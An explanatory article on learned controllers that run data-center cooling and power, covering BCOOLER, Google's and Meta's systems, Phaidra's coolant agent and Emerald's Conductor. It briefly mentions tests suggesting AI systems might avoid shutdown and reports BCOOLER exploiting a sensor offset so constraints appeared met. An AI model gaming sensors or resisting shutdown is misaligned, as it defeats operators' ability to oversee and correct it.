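# Risks of AI systems controlling the physical infrastructure they run on

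## How a data center is powered, cooled and controlled

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones now train and serve AI models. Some operators also let AI partly control the equipment. In place of fixed rules, a learned controller (one that bases its choices on a model trained on data or in simulation) sets water temperatures and switches machines on and off. If the controller runs on the same computers it cools or powers, its actions can affect whether it keeps running, and possibly whether people can switch it off. Most controllers in use today are narrow optimizers with no model of their own shutdown. The concern that AI systems might avoid shutdown comes from tests of language models and from theory.

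### From the grid to the chip

Electricity enters a campus at the point of interconnection, where the utility's network meets the customer's. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (banks of breakers and switches) connects the site to the grid or to its own standby generators. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and power electronics that keeps the servers running when the supply is interrupted. Distribution units split the power among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside each rack, power supplies and voltage regulators lower the voltage to the one volt or less that a processor needs.

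Every stage of power delivery turns some of the energy into heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supply and 8–12% in the regulators on the circuit board. Together, these stages lose roughly 15–23% of the energy before it reaches the chips.

Power systems vary between data centers. At Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, alternating current goes straight to the rack. There, 32 rectifiers convert it to direct current at 380 volts, and smaller converters lower it to 48 volts (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024, *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*). Four rectifiers share each output line, so the servers on that line keep running if one rectifier fails.

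Much of a data center's power system acts automatically. When the grid voltage dips deeply, for long or repeatedly, protection circuits or the UPS switch the servers to battery and then, if the problem lasts, to generators. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) recommends that grid planners who do not know a site's settings should assume that a dip below 70% of normal voltage for 20 milliseconds will trigger the switch. Returning to grid power takes much longer, because the generators typically have to run for 20 to 30 minutes first. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of load in PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia, switched to backup supply after a single fault that the grid's protection had cleared correctly. The first sites to disconnect raised the grid's voltage, and the overvoltage caused others to disconnect. Owners set the logic for these switches,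 often without disclosing it, and firmware updates change it.

### From the chip to the air

Nearly all the electricity that reaches a processor becomes heat. In a conventional hall, air handlers blow cold air to the front of the racks and collect the hot exhaust. That works for racks drawing 7–10 kilowatts, but AI racks draw 30 to more than 100, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin racks draw about 200. The usual solution is direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid flows through a metal cold plate fixed to each processor. The plates typically remove 70–80% of a server's heat and fans remove the rest, according to *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), a report from the Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability.

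The warmed coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers, where it transfers its heat to a separate loop of facility water before returning to the servers. The facility water carries the heat to the cooling plant, and its temperature largely determines how the plant removes that heat. If the water is warm enough compared with the outdoor air, a cooling tower can shed the heat by evaporation, or a dry cooler (a very large radiator) can shed it without using water. If not, a chiller (a refrigeration machine) has to move heat from the colder water into the warmer air, which takes a good deal of electricity. Running the coolant warmer can avoid this electricity use. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes coolant at up to 45°C, which is warm enough for sites in many climates to reject their heat with the chillers off.

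Frontier has three such loops in a chain, ending in cooling towers. The loops carry away 8 to 28 megawatts of heat, depending on what the machine is computing, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

The standard measure of how much a site spends on everything other than computing is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total facility energy ÷ energy delivered to the IT equipment

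Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers receive over the same period. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead use 0.2 units of energy for every unit the computers receive, or about 17% of the total. Ko and colleagues simulated a mid-sized data center and got an annual PUE of 1.43 with air cooling and 1.25 with warm-water cooling. Losses in the rack power supplies and regulators normally count as computing energy, and PUE does not measure water use or carbon emissions.

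### The layers of control

At the bottom are the field devices: temperature, pressure and flow sensors, and the valves, pumps, fans and breakers that do the physical work. A local controller reads a sensor and adjusts a device to hold a setpoint, the target value. Most use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. For a cooling loop, let *e* be the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The controller's output is

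u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error. The second grows while an error persists, which removes a steady offset. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. An engineer tunes the three constants. If coolant leaves a CDU at 42°C against a setpoint of 40°C, the loop opens the facility-water valve further until the coolant returns to 40°C.

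PID control is cheap and well understood, but *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (Abera and Chen, 2026) observes that it responds only to errors that have already occurred, cannot use a forecast and cannot pursue a wider objective. For example, a PID loop set to 40°C will hold that temperature even if 43°C would be just as safe and much cheaper.

In most plants, the building management system (BMS) chooses the setpoints. It reads the sensors on site and commands the equipment, following a sequence of operations, which is a set of fixed rules for when to switch each machine on or off and which setpoints to give it. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why the rules rarely come close to the best possible efficiency: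 there are an enormous number of setpoint combinations, the best one changes with the weather and the load, and equipment changes as it ages.

Supervisory control means choosing setpoints and switching equipment, while the local loops carry out those choices. A learned controller usually replaces the sequence of operations at this layer, and the BMS can check its commands before passing them on. Protective trips are simple, separate devices or circuits that stop equipment at a fixed limit, whatever the controller commands.

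Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) that does the computing. Separate teams have usually run the two. Davis and Bizo write that the facilities team used to deliver cold air to the front of the rack, and the IT team was responsible for everything behind it. Liquid cooling has made this division less clear, since some CDUs now arrive inside racks that the IT team bought with little input from the facilities team. Control software also links the two sides. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data centers, uses live power readings from the racks to command the CDUs. This gives earlier warning of heat, but it also creates a connection between the computing equipment and the physical plant that a hall with separate controls does not need.

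### How fast things change

A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, can change its power draw within microseconds. Its power supply smooths the change a little, so a whole facility takes about 50 milliseconds to ramp, according to Cheerla. AI training is unusual because thousands of GPUs change together as they compute, stop to exchange results and start again. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second, and that such steps recur every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its load changes gradually over minutes or hours. Software on the cluster can reduce the swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that keeps power draw up during the pauses.

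Coolant responds far more slowly. Phaidra says a conventional PID cooling loop lags by three to five minutes, because the liquid takes time to warm and the loop reacts only once a sensor registers the change. Phaidra sells a faster product, so this figure may be nearer the slow end of the range. Operators commonly compensate by overcooling. Designers can also add volume to the coolant loop, which absorbs heat while the central plant catches up, according to an engineer's column for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

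If the coolant stops flowing altogether, servers can start to slow down in less than a minute. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia tested this in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017) by switching off both pumps feeding a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers. With coolant at 45°C, the most powerful type of server began to throttle (cut its clock speed to limit heat) after 23 seconds at full load and 56 seconds at quarter load. Starting with coolant at 20°C extended those times only to 34 and 82 seconds. Before throttling began, the hot chips leaked more current and drew about 6% more power at full load, which heated them further.

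Those processors were rated at 160 watts. ASHRAE, the main professional society for cooling engineers, asks for tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip in its call for research proposals, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*. It also notes that nobody had published acceptable rates of temperature rise for such failures. So a modern AI server running near the limit of its cooling could well have less than 23 seconds. Davis and Bizo give "seconds" for the common kind of cold plate, 30 to 60 seconds for plates in which the coolant boils, and minutes for servers submerged in tanks of fluid. ASHRAE cites thermal time constants of five to ten minutes for air-cooled servers.

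Most data centers connect their servers, but not their cooling, to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). After a power cut, the cooling restarts only once the generators start, which can take up to a minute. This barely affects an air-cooled hall, but a heavily loaded cold-plate system would throttle or shut down before the pumps restarted, unless the operator had also put the pumps on battery power.

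Neither an operator nor a supervisory controller that acts every few minutes can diagnose a fault in 23 seconds, so the chips, local controllers and trips have to provide protection at that speed. A supervisory controller's mistakes usually take effect more slowly, because a bad setpoint has to warm a large body of water before it warms a processor, and staff or the BMS may have time to step in. However, a controller with authority to switch pumps off could directly cause a fast failure.

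### Reinforcement learning, with a chiller as the example

Many learned controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the measured results of its actions. Luo and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind and Google, built a controller of this kind for chiller plants at two commercial sites, and it illustrates all the parts of the method.

The *state* is what the controller has to go on: 50 values describing conditions such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are running, refreshed every five minutes. An *action* is one set of commands, in this case 12 numbers covering setpoints and on/off switches. The *reward* scores each five-minute step and equals the negative of the energy the plant used, so less energy means a higher score. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The *horizon*, T, is how far ahead the controller counts rewards. Training looks for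 the policy that maximizes the expected sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The maximization is subject to limits on the commands and on future sensor readings.

A controller that looked only five minutes ahead would tend to switch a chiller off, since energy use falls at once while the water stays cold for a while. The plant later has to use energy to cool the warmed water back down, and a longer horizon takes both effects into account. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and used a fixed look-ahead window, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand than discounting. Their controller learned to predict the plant's average power over the window for any state and candidate action. At each step, it searched about 100,000 candidate actions, discarded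 those it predicted would break a limit, and usually chose the best of the rest. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the conventional sequence of operations.

The reward depends only on the plant's energy use, not on whether the controller keeps running. If someone disconnected the controller, the plant would go on cooling under its old rules.

### Where the controller runs

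The risks of a control policy depend heavily on where it runs. In the simplest case, it runs on computers that do not depend on the plant it controls. The two commercial sites come close to this. An external agent sent recommendations to the BMS of a university campus and of a building with shops and apartments, and neither plant was built to cool the agent's computers.

A data-center operator can instead run the controller somewhere in its own wider cloud. The computers that choose the setpoints may then be in a different building from the one they cool, so a cooling failure in one hall would not necessarily stop the controller. But the two buildings share an owner, and often networks, administrators and software. An operator that shifts jobs between sites could also unintentionally move the controller into the hall whose chillers it controls.

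A self-hosted controller runs on equipment whose power, cooling or job scheduling it controls. It need not be a large AI model. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes running trained control policies on small computers inside the facility. Such a computer is self-hosted if it draws power from the UPS it manages or sits in the room it cools. A small policy like this would fail when the equipment it controls fails, but it could not represent that dependence. A capable AI agent that schedules jobs and adjusts cooling for its own cluster would be just as dependent on the equipment, but would have much more information about that dependence.

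## How learned controllers run cooling plants

In July 2016, Google announced that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool one of its data centers by 40%. The announcement, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), describes a system that recommended settings for the cooling plant. Its neural networks learned from temperatures, power readings, pump speeds, setpoints and other data that thousands of sensors had already collected. One ensemble (a group of networks trained to make the same prediction) estimated the site's future PUE. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommending settings likely to break an operating limit. Human operators carried out the recommendations, but a later Google system, announced in 2018, sent its commands to the plant directly.

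The 40% reduction applies only to cooling energy. Evans and Gao report a smaller reduction of 15% in the site's total PUE overhead, because overhead also includes electrical losses. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, for example, cutting the overhead by 15% would lower the PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the site's total energy.

Google's announcement gives few details of the method. The best public account of this kind of controller is of BCOOLER, which Luo and colleagues tested on chiller plants at two commercial sites. They describe its core algorithm as "similar to" the one that cools Google's data centers.

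### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER's designers selected its 50 observations from 176 available. At each five-minute step, it has about a minute to choose its 12 commands. It first lists possible actions. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations, so the program builds them up one setting at a time and drops any value that breaks an action constraint, which is a limit on the command itself. For example, a chiller's setpoint had to be between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). Most of the values it tries are close to the current setting, with a few further away. This leaves about 100,000 candidates, all of which are certain to satisfy the action constraints.

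Observation constraints are harder to satisfy because they limit future sensor readings, which BCOOLER has to predict. It uses an ensemble of ten neural networks. Each takes the 50 observations and a candidate's 12 commands and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings will reach in that time. The networks have the same design, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more in situations that are rare in the data, so BCOOLER uses the size of the differences as a measure of uncertainty.

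It keeps a candidate only if, for every observation constraint,

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the filter is. (For a lower limit, the signs are reversed.) Luo and colleagues set α to 1. Among the candidates that pass, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted power, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty about the power.

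Suppose that the chilled water must stay at or below 7.0°C, and that three candidates remain. These numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Predicted power, μ ± σ | Predicted peak temperature, μ ± σ | Temperature μ + σ | Power μ + σ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 kW | 6.8 ± 0.4°C | 7.2°C | 405 kW | Rejected |
| B | 415 ± 5 kW | 6.7 ± 0.1°C | 6.8°C | 420 kW | Chosen |
| C | 410 ± 20 kW | 6.5 ± 0.2°C | 6.7°C | 430 kW | Allowed |

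Candidate A has the lowest predicted power use, and the networks predict on average that it will keep the water 0.2°C below the limit. But their predictions differ by more than that, so BCOOLER rejects A. Candidate C has a lower average predicted power use than B, but the prediction is less certain, so BCOOLER chooses B after penalizing uncertainty.

About 5% of the time, BCOOLER explores instead, favoring actions whose power use is less certain. It would then be more likely to try C than B. This produces data about settings where the networks' predictions are uncertain. Exploratory actions must pass the same temperature filter, so A would still be excluded.

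The filter depends on the accuracy of the predictions. All ten networks learn from the same plant's data, so if that data is misleading, they can all make similar wrong predictions. The standard deviation would then be small, and the filter would let a bad action through. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER will satisfy the observation constraints if its prediction model is correct, but that nobody could guarantee this for future readings.

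The team wrote separate rules for the number of chillers and left the remaining settings to the networks. Each chiller had to wait two hours between switches so that it would not cycle on and off too often. Before turning one off, a controller would need to know whether the others could cope for the next two hours, which is much longer than the networks' 15-minute window.

BCOOLER retrains its networks every day on all the data collected so far. Each day adds only about 300 examples, but the controller still changes slightly, so an engineer's check of one version doesn't fully cover the next.

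### Three months at two sites

At both the campus and the mixed-use building, the baseline was the existing sequence of operations from Trane, which supplied the building management systems and took part in the work.

The weather and the number of people in a building affect cooling energy far more than a 10% improvement in control would. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated daily between BCOOLER and the fixed rules for three months. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, since the plant was still responding to the previous controller, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The savings of 9% and 13% come from this comparison.

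This design is stronger than comparing one month with the next. The baseline was also fairly demanding, because engineers had tuned the fixed rules while preparing the sites for AI control. However, both tests took place between the hot and cold seasons. BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low load, and less when the equipment was close to full capacity and there were fewer choices to make. A test in midsummer might well have found a smaller saving.

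Some of the saving came from a trade-off between the cooling towers and the chillers. The towers can use more energy to produce colder water, which lets the chillers use less. The fixed rules used the same setpoint for this water in all the conditions that Luo and colleagues compared. BCOOLER usually chose a lower one, which used more energy in the towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

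### Trouble with constraints and data

Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to write down every such judgment in advance as a mathematical rule. The team worked with Trane and the managers to define 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. One temperature limit was a formula with six inputs, some measured and some chosen by the managers, and any of them could change over time.

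The action constraints sometimes conflicted, so that no action satisfied them all, and BCOOLER returned control to the fixed rules of the sequence of operations. In other cases the constraints ruled out good actions. The team discovered this when they saw the fixed rules taking actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take, and they worked with Trane to relax the limits. Each time, a person had to decide whether a constraint was protecting the equipment or was a mistake.

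BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, at about the same rate as the fixed rules. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The violation counts are therefore hard to interpret, since a violation could result from a bad decision, an unrealistic limit or an unusually hot afternoon.

A more serious problem was that early versions of the networks ignored the commands they were supposed to evaluate. Their training data covered less than a year of operation under the fixed rules, which had kept many settings constant. A network could score well on the usual measure of prediction error by predicting energy use from the weather and the load alone. But it predicted nearly the same energy use for every candidate action, so it was useless for choosing between them.

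The team found this by varying one command at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. For instance, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. They wrote a few dozen such checks and used the combined score as the main test of whether to deploy a new model. They also limited each prediction to relevant inputs and trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much. The fixed rules' data included no cases, for example, where the number of condenser pumps changed independently of everything else.

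Sensors also caused problems. Some stuck at one value, some gave physically impossible readings, some slowly drifted out of calibration, and some used different units from the limits they were checked against. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F on the main pipe.

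Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy, but it was safe only if the sensor on the main pipe was the accurate one. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same behavior would have sent water at 47°F to the building while every constraint appeared to be satisfied. A controller that optimizes against a sensor will tend to exploit the sensor's errors, whether or not it represents them as errors. Recalibration would also make the learned correction wrong until the networks had enough new data.

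### Other ways to learn a cooling controller

BCOOLER learns partly by experimenting on a working plant. Other teams have made different choices about how much to experiment, what the controller may adjust and how to enforce limits.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for the air handlers that cool the server floor in one of Google's large data centers. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan a series of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new readings. The controller did this every 30 seconds, setting the fan speed and water valve of each of several dozen air handlers to keep temperature and air pressure close to their targets while using little power and water.

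Another controller used a much simpler model than BCOOLER's. It assumed that the next sensor readings were a weighted sum of recent readings and commands, and that each sensor's reading depended only on nearby equipment. To learn the weights, the controller made small random changes to every fan and valve for about three hours. Fixed ranges and a maximum step size limited these changes.

When Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a week of data from the existing PID controllers, it had 56 times as much data as those three hours had provided, but the resulting controller cost about 7% more to run under comparable conditions. The PID data had the same weakness that affected BCOOLER, because a controller that holds everything steady produces little data on what its commands do.

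The MPC system cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9% compared with the PID controllers. However, it ran for only about a day in each configuration, compared with a week of PID control. The PID controllers were also cheaper when the load was light and the supply water was cool. The savings may therefore depend on operating conditions, and a longer test would cover more of them.

Meta avoided experiments on live equipment by training its controller in a simulator. Most of its existing data centers use outdoor air for cooling, and the controller sets only how much air the supply fans should deliver. Meta's engineers built a physics-based model of a building, including its construction, cooling equipment and control rules. The training algorithm starts from real past conditions, tries many airflow settings in the simulator, and updates the controller using those that gave the best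 results. The simulator can also produce weather and loads the site has never experienced, and engineers can train a controller for a new building before it has any operating history.

In a pilot region where it has run since 2021, the controller reduced supply-fan energy by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so cutting airflow by about 7% would be enough to explain the energy savings. By August 2026, Meta had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centers. Most of its newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, so the controller would have to manage different equipment there.

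A controller trained in a simulator can learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns entirely from a fixed set of past records, without a simulator or live experiments. This is risky when the records cover few situations, because the system may greatly overestimate the value of an action that nobody has tried. They therefore penalized actions that differed from those in the data. They also built some physics into the model, including a map of which air units affect which sensors and a requirement that its predictions be consistent when run forward and backward in time.

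In a study by Zhan and colleagues, a learned policy controlled fans and valves in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. The operator first let it run 4 of the 11 air units in a room, then 6, and later all of them. The researchers report energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of the safety limits over 2,000 hours of operation in 2024.

Zhan and colleagues' method includes a penalty in the reward that grows as the air in front of the servers approaches and passes a set temperature. Because the reward also depends on energy use, a large enough saving could in principle outweigh the penalty for a small violation. BCOOLER instead removes any action that it predicts will violate a limit before it compares the energy use of the rest. Zhan and colleagues also ran several methods in a small test room with 22 servers. Two other learned controllers used less energy than theirs because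 they let the air get too warm.

The absence of violations is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is only about 12 weeks. If violations happened independently and at a constant rate, 12 weeks without one would not be enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one every four weeks. The record provides even less evidence about rare events, such as a pump failing during a heat wave.

### The dispute over the evidence

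Few learned controllers have published results from real plants. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of methods for controlling cooling, computing jobs or carbon emissions. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation or on recorded data, and five used real infrastructure, including three production facilities. These proportions are uncertain because one person classified the papers, mostly from their abstracts, and the search covered only about 200 records. The review would also miss controllers that companies use without publishing anything. But the general pattern is plausible, since few operators would let a university experiment on a working data center.

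Most of the real-world evidence comes from companies assessing their own systems. Google's 2016 announcement includes a graph of one typical day, with the recommendations switched on and then off. Google did not report there how long the full test lasted or how the team allowed for weather and load. The 40% figure could be accurate for that site but a poor guide to savings elsewhere.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* says that Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. Their paper contains no such criticism and describes DeepMind as having demonstrated an improvement. The same article credits Lazic and colleagues with a 17.9% cost reduction, but that number comes from the mathematical score their controller was minimizing. The dollar saving in that comparison was 6%. The 9% figure comes from a version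 that controlled the temperature at the servers directly.

Peer review also left some questions about the MPC paper unresolved. One reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2018, asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system, or at least an explanation of why one was impossible. Another pointed out that the supply water temperature differed noticeably between tests of different models. Lazic and colleagues had grouped their results by water temperature and server load to reduce this problem, but a day of data per model leaves few observations in each group.

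Another difficulty is deciding which energy to count. A controller can appear to save energy by passing the work to equipment outside the measurement. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, analyze this for heating and air conditioning. Suppose that a new controller lets one room of a heated building get colder. Heat flows in from the neighboring rooms, and their heaters have to replace it. A report that covers only the first room will count the saving and miss the extra cost next door. In the simplest case, with steady prices,

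overstatement ÷ true saving = K₁₂ ÷ K₁₀

where K₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbors, and K₁₀ how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors. If the first is twice the second, the true saving is only a third of the reported one. For a room with no outside walls, the entire saving is an illusion.

Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled the whole building, and none of the others explicitly corrected for heat flowing between controlled and uncontrolled spaces. *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) later simulated a two-story house over one winter. Controlling only the ground floor overstated the savings by between 65% and about 190%, depending on the heating system and electricity prices. The size of the error would be different in a data center, which is cooled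 rather than heated. But air moves freely between cooling units in the same hall, so a test that counted only some of them could be badly wrong.

The results from China have a related weakness, because the reported savings leave out any extra work for the chillers that supplied the water. Zhan and colleagues measured the energy the air units used per unit of server energy. Their controller generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, though its reward included a small penalty for opening the valves. In one room, the air units' power fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts, while the servers drew more than 550. A fairly small increase at the chillers could cancel much of that gain. The highest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing tests in October and November with PID control in May, when the supply water may have been at a different temperature.

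BCOOLER's test measured the energy use of the whole chiller plant, which avoids most of this problem. It did not include the fans that distribute the cooled air, which might have to work harder when the plant supplies warmer water.

Researchers also disagree about whether Google's data-center system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) accepts BCOOLER as a real-world example but leaves out Google's system until a public first-hand source shows that it used reinforcement learning and not just predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of them at Google and DeepMind, provide some evidence by calling the core algorithms of BCOOLER and Google's 2018 system similar, but they don't fully describe the 2018 algorithm. The 2016 announcement describes networks trained on historical data to predict the results of different settings, which is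 closer to ordinary prediction followed by a search.

The boundary between reinforcement learning and MPC is blurred. BCOOLER, like an MPC system, predicts results and searches for the best action, and Lazic and colleagues describe their MPC system as reinforcement learning. For an operator, it matters more whether the controller experiments on live equipment. BCOOLER did so throughout its tests, while the MPC system did so for a few hours before taking control. Meta's controller and the one in China learned without live experiments. This removes the risk of a harmful trial during training, but it means their actions are first tested on the real plant when they take control of it.

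## AI that manages the clusters on which AI runs

BCOOLER's two plants did not cool AI clusters, but companies have since begun to use AI to manage the clusters that train and serve AI models. The best-documented systems each do one part of this work, such as adjusting coolant, limiting chip power, assigning jobs to machines or diagnosing faults.

### Cooling that follows the power meter

Phaidra's chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2016 announcement and led DeepMind's energy team. In March 2026, Phaidra reported live tests of a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses setpoints for coolant distribution units. One test ran on an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models, and another on racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. Phaidra and CoreWeave then began extending the agents to the rest of CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines.

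To shorten the conventional loop's lag of three to five minutes, Phaidra's agent uses feed-forward control, which means that it responds to a measurement of whatever is about to disturb the temperature, before the temperature moves. Here the measurement is the electrical power of the racks, which largely determines the coolant's temperature rise across each one:

ΔT = P ÷ (ṁ·c)

where P is the heat entering the coolant each second, ṁ is the mass of coolant flowing each second, and c is the coolant's specific heat. Suppose that water flows through a rack at 2 kilograms per second and the chips' power jumps from 40 to 100 kilowatts. The temperature rise across the rack will grow from about 5°C to 12°C. A power meter registers the jump within seconds, while the hot water still has to travel back to the CDU, pass through its heat exchanger and reach a sensor. In the meantime, the agent can send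 the CDU a lower setpoint. The local loop then opens the facility-water valve, and the extra cooling has already started when the heat arrives. Phaidra puts the remaining delay at under 10 seconds.

The agents change setpoints too quickly for anyone to approve each one. The operator who narrates Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) says they are used because the systems need coordinating faster than people can manage by hand.

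Phaidra measured overshoot, which is how far the coolant temperature rises above its setpoint after a sudden increase in load. The agent's overshoot was 75–80% smaller than that of a well-tuned PID loop. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* describes the same improvement as spikes falling from 5–6°C to about 1°C. In the operator's account of a 100-megawatt GPU cluster, spikes fell from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C. That would be a reduction of at least 83%, though the account gives 80%. The results are close enough that they could be the same effect under different conditions.

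This kind of test is easier to interpret than a comparison of energy use because the weather hardly changes during a load jump and Phaidra compared its agent with PID control on the same live systems. But all the figures come from the company selling the product. Phaidra, NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data-center operator Applied Digital wrote a white paper, which Phaidra keeps behind a sign-up form. Phaidra's public pages omit how long the tests lasted, how many load jumps they included and whether the agent ever made things worse. CoreWeave mentions "proactive cooling agents" in the description of a video about its data centers, which supports the claim that it uses them but doesn't show how well they work.

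It is also hard to tell how many sites have given Phaidra's software control of their cooling. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists several companies that have deployed its products, including Aligned Data Centers. But the deployment that Phaidra and Aligned announced in September 2026 was of Prism, an assistant for operators and technicians.

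The agent first learned in simulation, on detailed models of NVIDIA's clusters, and then kept learning on the live system without manual tuning. BCOOLER also learned on a working plant, but a mistake there would have left a building too warm, while a mistake at a coolant distribution unit could slow a training run within minutes. Phaidra has not published the limits it sets on the live agent's experiments. The company's plans for the savings include running warmer water and giving the servers the power this frees.

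Phaidra also hasn't disclosed which computers run the agent, so it may or may not run on the infrastructure it controls. Either way, nothing in its published design gives it a model of its own shutdown.

### Cutting power at the grid's request

Phaidra's agent reads the racks' power use but doesn't change it. Emerald AI, another NVIDIA partner, sells software called Conductor that reduces it. Grids have to be large enough to meet peak demand, which occurs for only a few hours a year, so a data center that can use less power during those hours may get a connection sooner. Emerald cites research suggesting that if data centers cut their use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year, or roughly 2% of the time, the United States could have room for up to 100 gigawatts of new data centers.

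*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test of Conductor on 256 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The local utilities required the cluster to cut its power use by 25% for three hours, ramp down and back up over 15 minutes each, and stay below its starting level afterwards.

Conductor depends on knowing which jobs can wait. The team put each job in one of four tiers, which allowed its average speed to fall by nothing, 10%, 25% or 50% over the test. They also measured in advance how each job's speed changed with its power supply. A simulator trained to predict these effects compared possible plans, and Conductor carried out the one it recommended. It had three ways to save power:

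- lower the power limit on a job's GPUs, which takes effect almost at once
- take some GPUs away from a job
- pause the job altogether

A training job has to save its progress before Conductor can pause or resize it. Conductor's central program writes each command to a shared cache. A small process on every server monitors the cache and applies any new power limit with NVIDIA's standard management tool.

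Protecting some jobs means larger power cuts for the others. Two of the four job mixes were half training and half inference (running finished models). In one of these, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs that Conductor could not slow. If every server drew the same power, the other 18 would have to cut their power use by an average of 44% to reduce the total by 25%. A mild power limit slows most jobs only a little, but the slowdown grows as the limit falls, and pre-training was more sensitive than the other work. Conductor combined power limits with pausing jobs during one utility's event, and paused and resized jobs without changing the power limits during the other's.

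Conductor met the utilities' requirements on both days. Colangelo and colleagues report that, across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, it achieved every required reduction and slowed no job beyond its tier's limit. However, they measured only the GPUs' power. Other parts of the servers and the cooling equipment also use electricity, so the percentage saving at the site's grid connection could have been smaller. Profiling every job beforehand also made the task easier than it would be on a cluster where customers submit new work all day.

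*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that dealt with some of these problems. The team ran Conductor for five days on 96 newer GPUs at a site belonging to Nebius, a cloud company. Conductor had no information on when jobs would arrive or finish, and the team used meters on the racks to estimate the power of the other equipment. National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute sent 22 requests, some without warning, based on real events. These included a lightning strike in 2019 and the surge in demand when British viewers switch on their kettles during a break in a televised football match. In the lightning test, power fell by about 30% within 40 seconds. Other requests lasted up to ten hours. Conductor met all of its more than 200 power targets.

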